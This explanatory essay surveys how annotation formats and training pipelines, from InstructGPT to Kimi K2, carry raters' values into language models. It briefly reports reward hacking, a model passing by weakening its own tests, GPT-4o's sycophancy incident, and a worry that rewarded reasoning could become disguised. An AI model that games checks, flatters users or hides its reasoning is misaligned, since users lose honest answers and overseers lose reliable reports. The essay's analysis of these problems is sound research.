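
| Distance from the raters' ranking | Anthropic's data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
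|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B chatbot before reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| The same chatbot afterward | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B chatbot before reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| The same chatbot afterward | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well. They also chose against a consensus among the principles less often than the raters did. On Anthropic's data, they did so in about 22% of cases, compared with 28.9% for the raters. One likely reason is that a model fitted to tens of thousands of choices averages out some of the raters' mistakes.

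Training with these reward models did not bring either chatbot closer to the raters. All four distances rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Buyl and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning may not be enough to transfer human discretion to a language model.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears in the table, because the researchers measured the two kinds of model differently. For a reward model, they checked which of two responses got the higher score. For a chatbot, they put both responses into a prompt and asked which was better. Reinforcement learning had trained the chatbot to write answers, and a model can learn to write more cautiously without getting better at judging other models' answers.

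Some results suggest that these small chatbots couldn't do the judging task at all. The Llama chatbot opposed the principles' consensus on about two thirds of the Anthropic pairs where it stated a preference, which is worse than chance. Mistral opposed it on 8% of those pairs but on 59% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, before any reinforcement learning. Larger models handled the same kind of prompt better. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had not trained on either dataset, were 35 to 37% away from the raters on Anthropic's data and 22 to 25% away on PKU-SafeRLHF.

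A more informative test would have each chatbot write its own answers before and after reinforcement learning, then check which principles the new answers favor. Until someone runs this test, the finding about reward models is the one to rely on.

### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

Even an accurate reward model reflects more than its raters' judgments. Developers usually build one from a pretrained language model, and it keeps some of that model's leanings.

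Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading public reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists class under agency, such as "success" and "skills", with the ranks of words classed under communion, such as "love" and "friends".

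Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On average, five of a Gemma model's top ten tokens were about communion and none were about agency. For a Llama model, an average of 3.7 were about communion and 2.3 about agency. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect something like a value.

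The public reward models differed in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest early in training, narrowed over roughly the first third, and then held steady. Larger datasets left a smaller gap, and the source of the data mattered little. It took around 100,000 comparisons to bring the two models close together, and in another test with Qwen as the base, even that many did not close the gap.

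Nvidia's HelpSteer2 had only about 10,000 pairs of responses. A dataset of that size could plausibly leave much of the base model's leaning in place, though the threshold may not carry over, because Nvidia's base model was far larger and its training method different. Two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a large gap, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

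Pretraining can therefore influence a chatbot in two ways. Reinforcement learning multiplies the chatbot's existing odds of giving one response over another by a factor that grows with the gap in reward. The existing odds reflect what the chatbot already tended to write, and the rewards partly reflect the leanings of the reward model's own base model. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot gives the rewards more influence, but it doesn't remove their leanings.

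The calculation also works backward, from any two models to the reward that would turn one into the other. Christian and colleagues did this for Gemma and Llama chatbots, giving more weight to tokens that at least one of the models was likely to produce. In the pair they describe in most detail, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting symbol, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size. The language models already differed in this way before anyone trained a reward model on them.

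The experiment establishes that identical labels can produce reward models with different leanings. It used one-word answers such as "Freedom" and "Love", which are not enough to infer what a model will advise a particular user about, say, a family quarrel. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in somewhat longer responses.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, reached a compatible result with finished chatbots. They trained every combination of two base models (Llama and Qwen), two preference datasets (Anthropic's and UltraFeedback) and two algorithms (PPO and DPO). Their test was about tact. Someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the model chooses what the speaker says from eight phrases such as "amazing" and "not amazing". A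 standard model of polite speech explains the choice as a weighted sum,

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

where the three terms are for informing the baker, making the baker feel good, and coming across as a particular kind of speaker. The researchers estimated the weights at several points in training.

Qwen gave more weight to informing than Llama did, regardless of the dataset or algorithm. Both models gave more weight to the baker's feelings after training on Anthropic's data than after training on UltraFeedback, but each shifted from its own starting point and the two did not converge. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of preference training.

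The design probably understates what the raters contributed. All the PPO runs used the same ready-made reward model, whose training data included parts of both datasets. The datasets could therefore affect those runs only through the prompts and an initial round of fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Training also lasted only one pass through the data.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

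None of these experiments varied the annotation format itself. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues did, but with simulated robots and cars in place of language models, and a program in place of raters. The program knew the true reward in each of ten environments, most of them walking or running tasks. From this it generated six kinds of feedback:

- ratings of a stretch of behavior from 1 to 10
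- comparisons of two stretches
- demonstrations by an expert agent
- corrections that improve on a given stretch
- descriptions, which assign a value to a whole type of situation
- comparisons of two such descriptions

Each format had 10,000 items. The researchers trained a reward model on each and then used it to train a new agent.

Other formats matched or beat comparisons. The two kinds of description generally did best, except in a swimming task, where demonstrations did. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, descriptions lost little accuracy, while ratings and comparisons lost more. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single format in one environment but was no better than average in another.

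A more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a better agent. Reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections correlated less well with the true reward than the others did, yet agents trained with them sometimes performed nearly as well as the expert. In another environment, the reward model was accurate but the agent was mediocre. So although Buyl and colleagues' reward models closely matched raters, chatbots trained on them might not.

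The ranking of formats itself has little bearing on language models. Each description in the simulation was an average of the true reward over a cluster of similar situations, which is far more reliable than a human rater's remark. The simulation also used demonstrations to train a reward model, by contrasting them with random behavior, whereas developers of language models mostly train the model to copy demonstrations directly. Finally, a running robot has one correct reward, but no single reward is correct when raters disagree about family loyalty.

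### Changing the raters and keeping the responses

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the raters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge a chatbot's replies to prompts related to gender. Every demographic group judged replies from the same pool of 1,761, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

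The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with DPO, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they were comparing. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings improved by 5.0 percentage points more than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the difference between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was 4.7 points. On toxicity, the difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings was 3.4 points. The raters' identity therefore had a modest effect on the models. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal, which limits how distinctive any group's model could be.

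Ali and colleagues also tested the effect of simplifying the ratings. Training on the full five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on a binary version of the same ratings, and keeping every rating reduced it about 53% more than using the majority vote.

Neither figure is purely an effect of format. The raters saw only the five-point scale, and the researchers merged its levels afterward, leaving out neutral ratings for the two-way version. People given a two-way choice may answer differently, as the studies that collected both scores and choices found. Keeping every rating also gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while a majority vote leaves one verdict for each of the 1,761 replies, so part of the 53% may come from having more data.

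### Filtering, and the other obstacles to a ranking

Raters' judgments may still influence a model after developers discard them. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes a case in which removing the obvious examples of a trait did not remove the trait. Gemini models sometimes express doubt that the year is 2026. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to 10,000 prompts, and the new model expressed the same doubt. For 734 of the prompts, the Gemini answer or an alternative answer from other models mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts made almost no difference, but keeping them and substituting the other models' answers removed the trait.

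These were a model's quirks, not a rater's values, and the researchers don't know exactly how the trait survived. But if opinions carry over in the same way, a developer could delete the demonstrations that contain an unwanted view and the model might still learn it from the same writers' remaining answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters can change many labels, but they did not train a model to see whether its behavior changed.

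Ranking formats by how well they transmit values requires separating the effect of the format from at least five other influences. Each study controls for one or two of them.

| Confound | Best available control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data volume | Christian and colleagues varied the number of comparisons; Metz and colleagues gave six formats equal numbers of items | Equal numbers of items are not equal amounts of work or information |
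| Order of stages | None of these studies; Bhatia and colleagues always fine-tuned first | Whether fine-tuning dominates because of its format or because it comes first |
| Different raters | Ali and colleagues gave each group the same pool of replies and used equal numbers of ratings | All raters used one format |
| Filtering | Google DeepMind compared dropping answers with replacing them | The answers came from models |
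| Pretraining | Christian and colleagues and Murthy and colleagues trained different base models on the same data | Neither compared annotation formats |

The order of stages is the hardest of these to get around. Demonstrations normally enter training first, when a pretrained model has no settled way of answering questions. Comparisons enter later, with a penalty for changing the model too much. An experimenter could fine-tune on demonstrations after preference training, or omit one stage. Google DeepMind omitted the later stages for Gemini and found that they added little to its safety scores, but this doesn't show what effect they would have had if they had come first.

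Annotation formats don't always correspond to training stages either. Murthy and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the responses that had won comparisons, so the models learned the raters' preferences partly by imitation. A rater who only chose between two responses can therefore influence the model as directly as one who wrote an answer, although the words and most of the positions still come from the model that wrote the drafts.

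## How the mix of formats changed from 2022 to 2025

Developers say they choose annotation formats for cost, speed and the quality of the answers. They rarely choose one for how well it carries raters' values into a model. Between 2022 and 2025, these priorities led developers first to have raters compare answers instead of writing them, and then to hand much of the writing and judging to language models.

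Developers' own reports make it possible to date the change, and two from 2024 are unusually detailed. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a model built partly to generate training data for other models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that published all the data it used after pretraining. No comparable report exists for the newest commercial models. Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

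In the table, a dash means the developer reports no such data. "Undisclosed" means the developer gives no amount or, in the last row, that outsiders cannot tell.

| Pipeline | Answers written by people | Human comparisons or scores | Edits by people | Rubrics or principles | AI feedback | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, March 2022 | 12,725 prompts | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | – | – | – | – |
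| Anthropic's assistant, April 2022 | – | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, 44,000 from red-teaming | – | – | – | – |
| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | – | 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness | – | 16 principles | 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness | – |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 comparisons | – | Templates for safe answers | – | – |
| Nemotron-4 340B, June 2024 | About 10,000 examples | About 10,000 scored pairs | – | – | Ranked most of the preference pairs | Math answers, formatting |
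| Llama 3, July 2024 | Small, undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – | Filtered training answers | Code tests |
| Tülu 3, November 2024 | Some of 939,344 examples | – | – | – | 354,192 pairs | Math answers, formatting |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – | 66,000 pairs | Math, code, logic |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – | General and human-written rubrics | The model compares its own answers | Math, code, instructions |
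| Vanguard's search project, 2026 | – | About 100 graded rewrites | – | 4 criteria | Grades for some 630,000 rewrites | Whether the search found the answer |
| Leading commercial models, 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

These figures can't be added together because they count different units. One prompt in OpenAI's ranking data yields between 6 and 36 pairs, Meta counted every pair separately, and each of Nvidia's pairs came with ten scores.

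### Llama 2 and the move to comparisons

Anthropic was already working without written demonstrations in early 2022. Bai and colleagues first trained a model to behave as it did when prompted with sample conversations, then went straight to comparisons. They did hire professional writers for a test, in which crowdworkers preferred the trained model's answers to the writers' about 57% of the time, but they warned that this preference might not hold for real tasks.

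Meta came to a similar view a year later. According to *Llama 2*, the company first used public collections of prompts and answers. Results improved when it set aside millions of these and used a few thousand better ones from its own vendors. It stopped collecting them at 27,540. When the researchers compared 180 of the human answers with samples from the model trained on them, they were surprised that the model's answers were often just as good. They then shifted annotation effort toward comparisons, and eventually had about 51 for every written answer.

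Many on the team initially preferred demonstrations because a full answer gives the model more to learn from. They changed their minds partly because of cost and time. They also argued that the quality of people's writing varies widely, so a model that imitates it also learns from the worst answers, and that the model's ability is limited by that of the best writer. People can recognize a good answer, such as a poem, that they couldn't write themselves.

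That is a decent argument about quality, though 180 examples is a small sample and Meta doesn't say how often the model's answer was better. It has little bearing on values, because a model's answer about a gambling brother can be as well written as a rater's and still recommend something the rater never would.

Comparisons go out of date in a way that written demonstrations don't, which is another reason Meta collected so many. A reward model becomes less accurate once the chatbot starts writing answers unlike those the reward model learned from, so the company gathered new comparisons every week on its latest models.

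Meta made more use of each comparison than most developers. Its raters marked a preference as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The reward model had to separate the two responses by a margin $m$ that grew with the strength of the preference:

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m)}}$$

With a reward gap of 1 between the two responses, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training keeps widening the gap. On Meta's helpfulness data, the resulting reward model matched raters' choices on 81% of the pairs marked "significantly better" but only 55% of those in the weakest category, where raters' own tastes presumably mattered most.

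Meta excluded every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that safer responses would also be better. In Coyne's terms, this treats raters as an extension of the developer, because Meta counted a verdict that contradicted its view as a mistake. A rater who thought a frank answer about drugs was worth the risk could record that opinion, but it had no effect on the reward model.

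The comparisons also partly replaced demonstrations. For much of the project, Meta had the chatbot write many answers to a prompt, kept the one scored highest by the reward model trained on the comparisons, and fine-tuned the chatbot on it. Raters' choices thus determined which text the chatbot imitated, although no rater had written it.

### Models take over the writing

A year later this method supplied much of the fine-tuning data for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the chatbot usually generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt from the annotation project, and the reward model selected one. For other data, models wrote both the problem and the solution. People contributed only small amounts directly. For programming, Meta acknowledged that intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed the model's faults, but said that synthetic data was cheaper, easier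 to produce in bulk, and not limited by what annotators knew. Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic programming examples.

InstructGPT's contractors had each decided whether to sound like a friend or a consultant. At Meta, engineers now decided much of the tone centrally. They gave the model instructions on tone and formatting when it wrote the candidate answers. They also limited how many examples contained "I'm sorry" or "I apologize", because early versions of the data were too apologetic. In addition, they filtered out excessive emojis and exclamation points.

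Among the developers that give figures, Nvidia went furthest in replacing human annotation with model-generated data. People annotated about 20,000 items for Nemotron-4 340B, and models generated over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* attributes the choice to the cost and slowness of human annotation and the shortage of good public data. Nvidia collected some 3,000 topics, most of them generated by a model, and had the model write questions about them. Models then played both user and assistant in three-turn conversations, and Nvidia discarded those that a reward model scored too low.

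At first a language model also ranked the responses for preference training. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, and Nvidia kept only the pairs for which it chose the same response both times. Nvidia later used the reward model trained on its raters' scores instead. On a benchmark's hardest conversational pairs, the reward model was right 87% of the time, compared with 54% for the language model. The last stage of training used 300,000 preference pairs, most of them ranked by the reward model, while human raters had scored about 10,000. A habit those raters shared, such as marking down a correct answer for being blunt, could therefore affect about thirty times as many pairs as they had read.

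Tülu 3 used no human comparisons. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rate four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, following instructions, honesty and truthfulness, and averaged the ratings. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and they picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. A response rated 5, 5, 3 and 3 averages 4, so it ranks below one rated 4, 4, 4 and 5, which averages 4.25. A human rater might have thought the first response more useful despite its errors, but the researchers had decided to count all four qualities equally.

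They had considered using Nvidia's human-scored HelpSteer2 but rejected it on legal grounds, because its prompts came from ShareGPT, whose users had never agreed to have models trained on their conversations. Human judgments can therefore be dropped from a pipeline for reasons unrelated to their quality.

### Constitutional AI

All these projects replaced human work mainly to save money or improve answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) also aimed to put the standard for harmlessness in writing. Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned from tens of thousands of choices by red-teamers, and nobody could read those choices and state the rule behind them. That assistant had also become evasive.

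1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a red-teaming prompt, often harmfully.
2. The model receives one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and criticizes its own answer in light of it. It then rewrites the answer to meet the criticism. This happens four times for each prompt, with a fresh draw each time.
3. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
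4. The new model writes two answers to each red-teaming prompt. A separate model reads both together with a principle and judges which is better.
5. The researchers train a reward model on these judgments and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning.

In the fourth step, the label is a probability rather than a choice. If the judging model gives answer A 80% and answer B 20%, the reward model's loss is smallest when it gives the same odds, which requires a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.4. A human rater's single click can't record that degree of doubt. But the 80% measures one model's confidence, and a model can be very confident about a question that divides the public.

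People still made all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons in this pipeline. They had also written 42,496 of the red-teaming prompts, to which a model added 140,335. Red-teamers therefore kept some influence over the subjects covered, but they no longer chose which answer was worse.

That influence passed to whoever wrote the principles. Anthropic's researchers said they had chosen the 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes, and thought a wider group should develop such lists in future. The choice of a principle matters more than any rater's choice because the principle applies to every prompt where the software happens to draw it. For example, a principle favoring the answer that best protects the user from financial harm would count against the loan to the gambling brother, and also against loans to sisters, friends and business partners.

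As with rubrics, the judging model has some discretion, because a principle may forbid harmful answers without defining harm. Written principles are easier to inspect than a large number of clicks, but reading them isn't enough to predict every verdict.

### OpenAI's rules and policies

OpenAI moved in the same direction in 2024, partly because of trouble with its raters. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that some annotators judging answers about self-harm favored those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which was useless to people elsewhere. The instructions were not specific enough, so the annotators relied on what they knew. Correcting such a mistake, or changing the policy, meant paying for new labels.

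The researchers instead described the wanted behavior as short statements that are true or false of a response, such as that it contains a brief apology or judges the user. For each type of request they specified which combinations were ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. A reply to someone thinking of self-harm should acknowledge how the person feels, for example, while a refusal to help with a serious crime should be short and free of lectures. A language model estimates the probability $p_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

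$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model. The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ on model-written responses, so that ideal ones outscored acceptable ones and acceptable ones outscored the rest.

The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of refusing what the policy forbids and answering what it allows, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. This is good evidence that rules enforce a policy more exactly than raters do. The test measured only agreement with the policy, so it doesn't show whether the policy is right.

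*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for teaching a model the safety policy itself. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave a model the part of the policy relevant to each prompt and had it reason about what the policy required. A judging model with access to the policy selected the best results. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from the prompts, so that it learned to recall the rules unaided. In reinforcement learning, the judging model scored further answers against the policy without seeing the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly might have taught the model to disguise it.

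Nobody had to write or label sample answers for OpenAI's method. Shan and Shao place it alongside Constitutional AI because both apply fixed principles to every prompt. Under Constitutional AI, the principles affect the model through revised answers and judgments, whereas OpenAI's model learns to cite the policy text in its reasoning. The exact wording chosen by policy authors, who succeed the raters, can therefore influence answers more directly.

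### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks need neither raters nor principles, because a program can check whether the answer is right. Lambert and colleagues call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model gets a fixed reward if its answer to a math problem matches the known solution, or if its response obeys an instruction such as "write exactly three paragraphs". Otherwise it gets none. Adding this as the final stage of training raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3's score on a test of grade-school math from 84.3% to 87.6%.

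DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed in January 2025 how far the method could go. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model using only rewards for correct answers and for the required format, with no demonstrations. The model answers each question several times, and an answer with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. On a difficult American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

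DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a chatbot can find ways to get high scores from such a model without solving the problem, and because retraining the reward model would have taken extra computing power.

People still choose the tasks and define success. R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for using a single language when it trained DeepSeek-R1. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer text they can read, a small value judgment that the company made once for every user. DeepSeek also had annotators clean up some of the model's reasoning for an initial round of fine-tuning. For general questions, it trained a reward model on pairs of responses that it had labeled using another of its models.

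For about a million programming conversations, Meta had Llama 3 write both the solutions and the tests for them. When a solution failed, the model could repair the code or change the test, so it could pass by weakening the test. Roughly 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and later corrected, but Meta didn't guarantee that the final solutions were correct.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, with a combination of automatic checks and rubrics for questions that no program can check, such as whether to lend money to a relative. The model compared pairs of its own answers under general criteria, such as clarity and objectivity, and under others that people had written for particular prompts. Moonshot first trained the model to judge answers using human and other preference data, then kept updating its judgment with results from tasks that a program could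 check. Two fixed rules barred answers from opening with praise for the user and from explaining how good the answer was. Moonshot acknowledged that its rubrics might favor confident answers even to ambiguous or subjective questions. It isn't obvious that a model that judges proofs well will also judge family advice well, since a thoughtful rater may mark down such advice for being confident.

### Ratings from ordinary users

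While developers were replacing paid raters, hundreds of millions of chatbot users became unpaid raters. Lambert says that many applications now show users two responses and ask them to choose one, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Some companies use the results only to compare models, and others train on them.

A user has more discretion than almost any paid rater, because nobody gives users guidelines. A thumbs-up can mean that the answer was correct, funny or flattering. Users also know what they meant to ask, which OpenAI's contractors had to guess.

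On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. People soon posted conversations in which it praised terrible ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed can favor agreeable answers. It also believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check.

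OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem, and none of its evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluation and trial results.

The update also made several other changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial separately. The explanation is still plausible. Lambert mentions that John Schulman, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since this may encourage flattery. With thumbs ratings, the same person always does both. A user who has already decided to help the gambling brother will probably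 enjoy hearing that this is generous, and can't yet know whether the loan will be repaid.

The ratings also do not amount to a public vote. Coyne argues that raters gain authority over a model's behavior only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer agrees to be bound by their ratings. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are self-selected, and OpenAI never promised to follow their ratings.

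### Collecting disagreement on purpose

Other researchers have used human comparisons to record how people's values differ. PRISM, for instance, linked each rater's scores to a profile of that person. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), from a team that included Meta researchers, introduced Community Alignment, a much larger dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries.

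The team first surveyed 15,000 people, in representative samples from the five countries, and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading language models. The usual way of collecting comparisons can therefore fail to record what raters prefer. If every response on the screen recommends putting personal freedom before tradition, a traditional rater can only choose the best-written version of a view they reject. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. Meta had tried to make Llama 2's pairs more varied by drawing the two responses from different versions of the model, but such responses may well reflect the same moral outlook.

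For Community Alignment, the researchers had a model write the candidate responses together and told it to make them reflect different values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The method addresses a problem that Bhatia and colleagues found, which is that pairs in common preference datasets hardly ever differ in stance. A model still writes all the options, so an outlook that the model portrays badly will look worse than it should.

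Even with better options, a developer must still decide what to do with the answers. A single reward model fitted to ratings from all five countries would still reduce their disagreement to one fixed gap. Coyne suggests that a developer may have reason to give minority groups extra weight if it regards raters as evidence of what a community thinks, or as the community's representatives, but not if it regards them as an extension of its own staff.

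### Who decides now

One decision can now affect more answers than it could in 2022, because it may be a principle, a rubric weight or the choice of a judging model. Headcounts don't support the broader conclusion that discretion has passed from many raters to a few experts, people who write principles, and judging models. About 40 contractors did the rating for InstructGPT, and at one point about 20 people had produced 80% of Anthropic's data. HealthBench later drew on 262 physicians, and more than 7,000 people worked on Nvidia's HelpSteer3.

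Companies still buy human judgments. Lambert writes that professional workforces currently produce the data for the most popular models and that good vendors can't keep up with demand. A small contract for preference data costs around $500,000 and might last six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Developers can spend millions of dollars on comparisons that never reach a final model.

Lambert also gives a reason to think the table may exaggerate how far the industry as a whole has abandoned human comparisons. Teams new to RLHF often skip human data because it is expensive and hard to manage, and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Many of the pipelines available to examine come from organizations that publish their recipes, and no openly released model comes with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Meta's reports show a sharp rise in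 the number of comparisons up to Llama 2 but give only percentages for Llama 3.

The evidence for a shift is strongest for refusals, formatting, mathematics and much of programming, where a developer can write down what it wants or check the output with a program. For open-ended advice, human choices still train reward models, which then select or rank far more text than people could read.

Raters who remain may have less latitude than one would expect from the money spent on them. Buyers and vendors agree on long instructions covering corner cases and priorities, and they use the first weeks of a contract for calibration. Buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. This process improves quality and also teaches raters what the buyer wants to see.

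According to Lambert, the other main uses of human labor now are writing prompts and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do. People who write prompts have some influence over which subjects a model trains on, much as red-teamers do.
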